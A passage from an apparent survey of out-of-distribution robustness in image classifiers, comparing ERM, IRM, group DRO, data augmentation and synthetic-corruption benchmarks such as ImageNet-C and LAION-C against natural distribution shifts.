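*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) has a similar gap in its argument. Its method penalises a network when the image regions behind its prediction change as the picture is rotated or moved. The paper reports 40.87 percent on ObjectNet, 1.75 points above the strongest rival, but the method also has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the comparison, so the trend would predict some of that lead, and perhaps all of it. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), which uses a network's own evidence regions to create altered training images, likewise presents its gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S as raw differences from conventional training.

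*CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of synthetic and ImageNet images. Accuracy on a shifted set of real photographs improved, while accuracy on ImageNet did not decline significantly. If ImageNet accuracy was in fact unchanged, the model moved up relative to the trend line. But fine-tuning on new images is as much a change of data as a form of augmentation, and the result covers only one network and one real test set.

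In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) rebuilt ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, so that a quarter-turn of the image rearranges the internal features in a predictable way, a property called equivariance. The network keeps four sets of features, one per orientation, and applies the same filter to each in a rotated form. Sharing filters cuts the number of parameters by a factor of six.

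Across nine datasets, and without pretraining, the new network beat the ordinary ConvNeXt by 10.26 points on average. Simply adding rotated images to the ordinary network's training made it 7.71 points worse. To check that the gains were real, the team also tested both networks on data from other sources. They fitted no accuracy trend, but they reported ID results for the same networks, which allows a rough check:

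| Training data and shifted test set | ID gain (points) | OOD gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets, then Tsinghua Dogs | +15.2 | +15.3 |
| PCam tissue images, then Camelyon17 slides from other hospitals | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| SUN397 scenes, then Places365 | +2.7 | +1.5 |

The large gain on dog photographs almost exactly matches the gain on the original pet photographs. The extra 0.4 points on the hospital slides is no larger than the variation between training runs, and the advantage shrinks on scenes. Two networks are too few to establish the slope of a trend, so these figures do not rule out a small effective robustness. But they are what we would expect if rotation equivariance made the network more accurate in general. Hölzl and colleagues also interpret them this way, describing the method as a way to learn from fewer images.

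The advantage depends on having few training images. It falls by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training data, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images, far fewer than ImageNet's 1.2 million. After pretraining on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 2.84 points on average across the nine datasets. Pretraining can also help a robustness method. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that augmentation beat larger models under some shifts when the networks started from ImageNet weights, but not when they trained from scratch. The equivariant ConvNeXt was tested on only one dataset from the 2020 testbed, ImageNetV2, where the ordinary pretrained network was 4.45 points more accurate.

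## Do training losses designed for shifted data beat ordinary training?

With data augmentation and new architectures, the network mostly still learns to lower its average error on the training images. That average can be low even if the network fails on a small share of images that become common after a shift. Another family of methods changes the training goal, using information about where each training example came from. The 2020 testbed left these methods out, so the evidence comes from benchmarks that run each method and ordinary training on the same network and compare OOD accuracy. This comparison measures relative robustness. The benchmarks don't fit a trend line, so a gain on them could still lie along the accuracy trend, but a method that gains nothing has failed regardless of the trend.

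Researchers call ordinary training empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all n training examples and searches for the model f with the lowest average loss:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) is the error score for example i. ERM assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The alternatives assume that the data come from several domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and that the differences between these domains give some indication of how future data may differ.

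### Three ways to change the loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f)

R_g(f) is the average loss in group g. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest one. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions, though not against a group absent from training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) aim to lower the worst-group loss by giving each group a weight that grows while its loss is high.

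Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is aimed at misleading cues. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from a network that has seen most cows on grass and most camels in deserts, and so learns the landscape instead of the animal. If 80 percent of cows stand on grass in one country and 90 percent in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every domain. Solving that problem directly is hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

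minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ is the whole network, Rₑ is the average loss in domain e, and w is a dummy multiplier on the network's output. If rescaling the output would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient with respect to w is not zero there, so the penalty is positive. The number λ is the weight on the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

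Y ≈ X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1)

The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ together gives X₂ 91 percent of the weight in a domain with σ² = 10 and 95 percent in one with σ² = 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both domains. ERM would rely on X₂ and fail badly in a domain where something other than Y determines X₂.

The remaining approach trains the network so that its internal features have similar statistics in every domain. CORAL penalises differences in the features' means and covariances between domains. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. This approach would backfire in the example above, because the variance of X₁, the reliable variable, differs between domains.

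To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, in which a network must sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that reads every digit correctly scores 75 percent. Colour agrees with the label on 80 and 90 percent of images in the two training domains but on 10 percent in the test domain. ERM scored 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent in the test domain, while IRM scored 70.8 and 66.9 percent.

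### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for generalising to new domains, testing them with different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives under one procedure, DomainBed, on seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, has four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) that share the same seven classes. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for five datasets and used a smaller network for the two digit datasets. Each method was run with 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, the values such as λ that training does not learn. They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

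The table gives average OOD accuracy in percent for ERM and five of the alternatives, under three ways of choosing among the 20 settings.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving one training domain out | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD (feature matching) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
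| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point in any column. In the first column, IRM and group DRO trail ERM mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet, so the table is better evidence that these losses fail to help than that they do harm.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ERM beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared them, for example by 67.5 to 65.5 percent on Office-Home. They credited a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, all of which usually raise ID accuracy too. They noted that older methods might improve with the same changes.

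### Choosing a model without the target domain

Researchers normally choose hyperparameters using a validation set from the same distribution as the test set. Here the test domain is supposed to be unknown, so no such set exists. Validation images from the training domains are a good substitute only if the new domain resembles the old ones. Holding out one training domain at a time for validation imitates the real task more closely, but each model then trains on less varied data.

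On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on which domains were used to choose settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2 percent accuracy over the three possible test domains and ERM averaged 58.5. When they chose settings on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 and ERM 52.0. The original experiment suggests why. On the training domains, a network with 87.4 percent accuracy looks far better than one with 70.8, and no one could tell from those images that the first relies on colour.

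IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table also rests on this dataset. On the other six, IRM trails ERM by about 1.8 points on average, even with tuning on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report such tuning only as a reference, since the task does not allow it. They also remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons, and anyone with labelled target images for tuning can also train on them.

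### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications, rather than more unusual shifts such as cartoons and coloured digits. The datasets cover text, molecules and program code as well as images. ERM performed much worse on the shifted data in all ten. A tumour detector's accuracy fell from 93.2 percent on slides from its training hospitals to 70.3 percent on slides from another hospital. To check that the new data were not simply harder, the team trained some models on a mix of old and new domains. On cell images, this raised accuracy on the new batches from 29.9 to 39.8 percent.

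Here are the OOD scores for six of the ten datasets:

| Dataset and shift | Measure (%) | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animals at new camera traps | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, cells from new laboratory batches | Accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW, satellite images from later years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
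| Amazon, reviews by new users | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Accuracy for the worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species, then averages over species. ERM came first on eight of the ten datasets, including the four not shown. CORAL's lead on iWildCam is 1.8 points, not much more than the 1.3-point standard deviation between ERM runs. The ranking on Camelyon17 means little because runs varied by 6 to 8 points.

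These failures are harder to attribute to the choice of validation data. Koh and colleagues tuned on a separate set of domains, such as camera traps that appear in neither the training nor the test set, and found this at least as good as tuning on ID data. They suggest that DomainBed got the opposite result because its datasets have few domains, which differ sharply, while iWildCam alone has 323 cameras. Another objection is that OOD accuracy closely tracks ID accuracy on some of this data, and there a loss meant to remove misleading cues may have nothing to correct.

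CivilComments is the one dataset where these losses clearly beat ordinary training. Its test groups all appear in the training data, but some are rare, and group DRO gives them more weight. CORAL and IRM also improved results there, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their own code, which sampled the rare groups more often, rather than to the losses.

### When the groups are known

The strongest results for group DRO come from data of this kind. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men. In MultiNLI, a language task, the rare group is pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other despite containing a negation.

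Their first attempt did little. On CelebA both ERM and group DRO classified the worst group correctly only 41.1 percent of the time. A large network can fit every training image, and once the loss is near zero in all groups, minimising the maximum is no different from minimising the average. Group DRO began to work when a strong penalty on the weights, or stopping training early, kept the network from fitting everything. After tuning each method, Sagawa and colleagues obtained these test accuracies, in percent:

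| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points while worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points. If average accuracy counts as in-distribution and worst-group accuracy as out-of-distribution, moving along a rising trend line could not produce this pattern.

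However, much of the gain doesn't require a special loss. Upweighting, which samples every group equally often, came close to group DRO on both image tasks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups matched the specialised methods, and that group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

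*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this more broadly, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. Without group labels, existing methods consistently beat ERM both when a misleading cue was correlated with the label and when some classes were rare. Retraining only the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points in the first case and 11.9 in the second, but lowered it by 0.4 points when the test groups were missing from training. This fits the WILDS results, in which reweighting helped with rare groups and nothing reliably helped with new hospitals or cameras.

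The choice of validation measure mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Picking the model with the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points compared with the best possible choice, while picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class lowered it by 1.8. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which means more false alarms, a serious drawback in medical diagnosis.

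Not every accuracy gap between groups comes from distribution shift. Koh and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether people stopped by police in New York were carrying a weapon. Its accuracy differed greatly between racial groups, but training specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help, probably because their data were noisier.

Recent work still relies on group labels. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method compared uses them for model selection, even those that ignore them in training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs them for all training and validation examples. Methods can also use unlabelled images from the target domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain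 Adaptation* (2026) reports large gains over ERM from using them on Waterbirds and CelebA, though feature-matching methods sometimes did worse than ERM. This is an easier problem than DomainBed's, which allows no target images.

### Comparisons since 2025

Little has changed for the older losses on the original kind of benchmark. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), with the pretrained network frozen, IRM and ERM both average 62.2 percent on PACS and differ by less than half a point on two other datasets. The paper's own method leads by 2 to 4 points.

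Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, chose settings using the training domains, and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their tables are somewhat more favourable to these methods. One method, MOOSA, which adds puzzle-like auxiliary tasks to training, has a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten of their main comparisons, by 1 point on sentiment analysis and 8 on diagnosing faults in motors. The rankings of other methods change a lot between tasks. MBCD, for example, leads on some kitchen videos and comes last on motor faults.

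Many newer methods for images start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) merges several fine-tuned models and reports an average accuracy of 79.0 percent on five DomainBed datasets, against 74.3 percent for ordinary training (ERM). The lead depends on how good the ERM baseline is. *ERM++* (2023), which only tunes ordinary training more carefully, reports a 15 percent improvement over plain ERM with vision transformers, so tuning could in principle explain the 4.7-point gap.

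*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compared methods with linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on frozen features. When the pretrained network was strong, competing methods' advantage over linear probing often shrank to near zero or turned negative, although the paper's own method kept a clear lead.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for the source of the high scores. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label. The closeness of this match was a good predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning, which was close to perfect for the best-matched images and could be almost zero for the worst. When they split the DomainBed images into well-matched and poorly matched sets,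 recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the target domain itself on the well-matched set. All of the methods did poorly on the other set, where the newer CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of older methods.

Pretrained models may already have seen images from the target domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not accounting for what pretrained weights may reveal about the test domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the usual benchmarks are now too easy for CLIP, possibly because its training data contained similar images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this suspicion with a controlled experiment. It trained CLIP models on web images from a single domain, either natural photographs or renditions such as drawings, and their ability to generalise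 to the other domain dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.

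## Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

The evidence indicates that gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to only some natural shifts, although researchers who test on synthetic shifts usually assume that a model that handles simulated fog will also do better on unfamiliar photographs. The gains tend to carry over when the new pictures differ in texture or fine detail, as paintings and blurry snapshots do, but mostly disappear when the pictures differ in what they show or how the objects are arranged.

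### How ImageNet-C scores a model

The best-known test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital changes, such as JPEG compression. Because some corruptions are much harder than others, the usual score divides a model's error by that of AlexNet:

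CE(f, c) = 100 × Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

Here E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, and lower is better. A plain ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 on Gaussian noise and 57 on brightness, and its mCE is 76.7.

The mCE does not adjust for accuracy on clean images. ResNet-152, a deeper network with no robustness method, has an mCE of 69.3, but it also makes fewer errors on clean images. Taori and colleagues therefore treated the corrupted images like any other shifted test set and computed effective robustness ρ from each model's average accuracy over all corruptions in the testbed.

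### A large gain that stays on the corrupted images

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepAugment, a form of data augmentation. The method passes each training image through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, but damages the network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, so that the output is distorted but still recognisable. The classifier then trains on the clean images and two distorted copies of the dataset, one from each kind of network.

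A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix averages 58.3 percent accuracy under the testbed's corruptions, compared with 41.6 percent for the plain network. Its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same (75.8 percent compared with 76.1), so general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Its effective robustness to the ImageNet-C corruptions is 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of those corruptions, even though DeepAugment and AugMix use none of the test corruptions.

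On ImageNetV2 the same model has a ρ of −0.08, which is 0.69 points higher than the plain network's. Its raw accuracy improves by only about a third of a point, compared with nearly 17 points under corruptions. The small rise in ρ may be real, since the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment alone and a larger network with both methods also have a higher ρ than their plain versions, by 1.5 and 0.6 points. But the plain ResNet-50 in this comparison has the lowest ρ of the six in the testbed, which makes any model compared with it look better.

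### Correlations across the testbed

Taori and colleagues checked whether this model was typical by comparing the effective robustness of all the non-standard models under corruptions with their effective robustness on natural shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, so effective robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in effective robustness to that shift. It was −0.01 for ObjectNet and higher for the two sets of video anchor frames, at 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust.

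An average over many corruptions might hide a few that predict well, so the team also tested each one separately. None predicted robustness on every natural shift. The brightness corruption came closest in the version saved as JPEG files. Its correlations were between 0.39 and 0.56 on the four sets of photographs and anchor frames, but only 0.16 on ImageNet-A. Brightness is also a fragile proxy, because its correlations depend on how the images were saved. When the team computed the same brightness change in memory, without the extra compression, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 on ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 on ObjectNet.

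*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural corruptions much better than others. But corruptions that predict robustness well are not necessarily good to train on. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes has a ρ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for a plain ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe.

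### Training on the corruptions themselves

The brightness model is one of the 14 ResNet-50s that the team trained on corrupted images. All 14 had lower ImageNet accuracy than the plain network trained with the same recipe. Eight also had lower average accuracy under corruptions, even though the average usually includes the corruption they had trained on. Training on fog, for example, does not make a network robust to noise. The best of the 14 trained on four corruptions at once and averaged 51.8 percent accuracy under corruptions, against 42.1 percent for the plain network.

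On the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, however, several of these models had both a positive ρ and a positive τ:

| Corruption used in training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under corruptions (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ρ on YTBB-Robust | τ on YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 73.6 | 41.8 | −0.21 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
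| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.21 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Pixelation | 68.5 | 39.6 | 1.17 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Greyscale | 63.3 | 28.3 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 1.8 |

The JPEG-trained network lost 2.5 points on ImageNet and gained 6.3 on the video frames, a much larger effect than any augmentation had on ImageNetV2. Its average accuracy under corruptions was slightly below the plain network's, so that average would not have identified it as the better network for video. Taori and colleagues did not determine the cause. One possible cause is that frames from online video carry compression damage much like that in a JPEG file, though this would not explain the greyscale result. The gains of about 2 points for pixelation and greyscale are within the sampling error of a set this small. The bug in some YTBB-Robust scores is another reason for caution.

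### The case for carry-over

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that conclusions like these came from too few kinds of natural shift, and that existing test sets changed several things at once. They built four new test sets.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude such pictures. The images came mainly from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers filtered the results, and the researchers then checked them by hand. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found by adding the word "blurry" to the class name. It is a natural counterpart to the simulated blur in ImageNet-C.

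The other two sets come with their own training data, so that one factor can change at a time. In StreetView StoreFronts, the task is to classify the business in a Google StreetView picture as one of 20 types. The training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system, and each test set changes only the year, the camera or the country (to France). In DeepFashion Remixed, the task is to identify the clothes in a photograph. Each of its eight test sets changes the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.

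On the first two sets, augmentation clearly helped. All figures are error rates in percent:

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| With speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| With style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
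| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 54.3 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, while error on ordinary photographs stayed the same. This is strong evidence of a gain beyond what the accuracy trend predicts, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not compute ρ. Their similar claim for larger networks is weaker, because ResNet-152 also makes fewer errors on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of its lead. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 images, so each error rate has a 95 percent interval of about 3 points either way. The combination's 7-point gain is therefore more secure than the smaller ones. The models also ranked in a similar order on real and simulated blur, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as support for using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for real corruptions.

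Augmentation did little to offset the change of country. The plain ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2 percent of new storefronts from the training countries and 56.7 percent of French ones. AugMix, the best of the augmentations, lowered the French error rate only to 55.4 percent, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 percent. The team could test only augmentation here because they were allowed to keep each version of the images for just 30 days.

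On the clothing images, AugMix raised mean average precision from 77.6 to 80.4 on ordinary test images and from 55.1 to 57.3 on average over the shifted sets, so the gap between the two did not shrink. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that nothing they tried improved the shifted scores much beyond what the ordinary scores explained, which matches the finding of the 2020 testbed.

### What separates the two kinds of shift

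Taori and colleagues replied by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed, and they confirmed the gain. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNeXt-101 (a larger relative of ResNet) had a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and the ResNet-50 had 10.2. Only some models with extra training data or adversarial training did better. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment gave no effective robustness.

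They also found that the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R depends on which models are included. It is 0.35 over all non-standard models, but 0.76 over only those with interventions other than adversarial training. Pooling different kinds of model can therefore hide a real relationship, which may also have happened with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2. But the finding that DeepAugment brings no clear gain on ImageNetV2 does not depend on any correlation.

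The two groups mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about which shifts to generalise from. Hendrycks and colleagues' explanation fits both sets of results. They propose that augmentation helps when the shift changes texture and local image statistics, meaning the patterns formed by neighbouring pixels. Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture. Augmentations that distort texture during training reduce this reliance, which helps when a painting replaces the texture or a blurry photograph smears it. ImageNetV2 images come from the same website as ImageNet's and have much the same textures. A French bakery differs from an American one in its architecture, and a half-hidden coat keeps its texture. Distorting texture during training doesn't teach a network to handle differences in architecture or partly hidden objects.

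The explanation came after the results, and the team did not measure how much texture changes in each test set. The storefront pictures are also a weak test, because a different camera or year raised the plain network's error by at most 1.4 points, so there was almost no lost accuracy for an augmentation to recover.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure how closely training augmentations resemble test corruptions. They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained each network on images altered by one type of simple change, then tested it on motion blur, which it had not seen in training. Geometric changes helped a lot and colour changes did not. The training procedure overlays several altered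 copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

To measure the resemblance, they describe any change t to an image by its average effect on a trained network's last hidden layer, f̂:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The distance between an augmentation method A and a corruption C is then

d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average over c in C of f(c) ‖

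where a is one random alteration that the method can produce, and c is one random instance of the corruption. The minimum matters because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the team trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. They then built 512 augmentation methods from every subset of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods that came closer to the corruption usually did better on it.

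This suggests that a method can score well on ImageNet-C because its distortions happen to look like the test. To check, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, with severities chosen so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found the new set about equally hard. They called the set ImageNet-C-bar. The table gives each method's reduction in error, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training:

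| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it, while the broader methods kept more than half. Five models whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as extra data, showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Gains also varied by corruption, with DeepAugment plus AugMix cutting the error by 31 points on one type of patterned noise and by about 2 on a corruption called inverse sparkles.

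Mintun and colleagues did not test natural shifts, but they suggest that similarity could explain why the two earlier groups disagreed, since each used different synthetic and natural images. Their distance measure could help researchers choose corruptions that resemble the real conditions they care about. They also recommend keeping some dissimilar corruptions out of development for a final test. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so this advice still matters.

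### Simulated and real weather

Hendrycks and colleagues matched only one ImageNet-C effect, blur, with its own natural test set. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real versions of several others, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The team tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

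Average scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.759. For individual conditions the agreement varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average and could spare researchers from collecting photographs in bad weather. That goes too far, since they compared raw scores without adjusting for accuracy in clear conditions. The same adjustment matters in classification. An earlier study of video frames found correlations near 0.95 with colour corruptions, while Taori and colleagues found correlations from 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's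 lack of this adjustment.

### When the corruptions are no longer new

ImageNet-C was out-of-distribution for networks trained on clean, curated photographs. Many current models train on billions of web images, including blurry, noisy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model has trained on similar images. They searched LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions.

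Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another redraws it in short vertical lines, and a third covers it with small patches from other images. The other three are digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. To compare models with people, the team grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat". In a trained network's feature space, LAION-C is at a distance of about 70 from the web images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

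Models with similar ImageNet-C scores differ widely on LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60 percent on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so some models ranked differently on each. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy also differ widely on LAION-C. Three models that scored between 85.4 and 85.6 percent on ImageNet scored 36.4, 42.2 and 47.1 percent on LAION-C. The team did not fit an accuracy trend, but this spread of more than 10 points is far larger than any seen on ImageNetV2 among standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

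The best model reached 67.5 percent on LAION-C, compared with 55.2 for the best human observer and 47.0 for the average one, although people saw each image for only 2.5 seconds. Li and colleagues read this as real progress on unexpected input. But models beat people most clearly when patches or shapes covered nearly the whole object, and the team suspects that the models used the background still visible, which may explain some of their lead. A network that identifies a boat from a strip of water would do well on this test but could fail on a boat in a car park, so a high LAION-C score does not guarantee accuracy on natural shifts such as ObjectNet.

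## Does adversarial training help under natural shift?

Adversarial training also uses altered images, but it chooses each alteration by attacking the network rather than at random. It is probably the most effective defence against such attacks, and researchers hoped it would also help on unfamiliar photographs. On new photographs of ordinary objects, adversarially trained networks are about as accurate as the trend predicts from their lower ID accuracy. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions, they often do better than ordinary networks, sometimes by a wide margin.

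### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(x̂, y; w) ]

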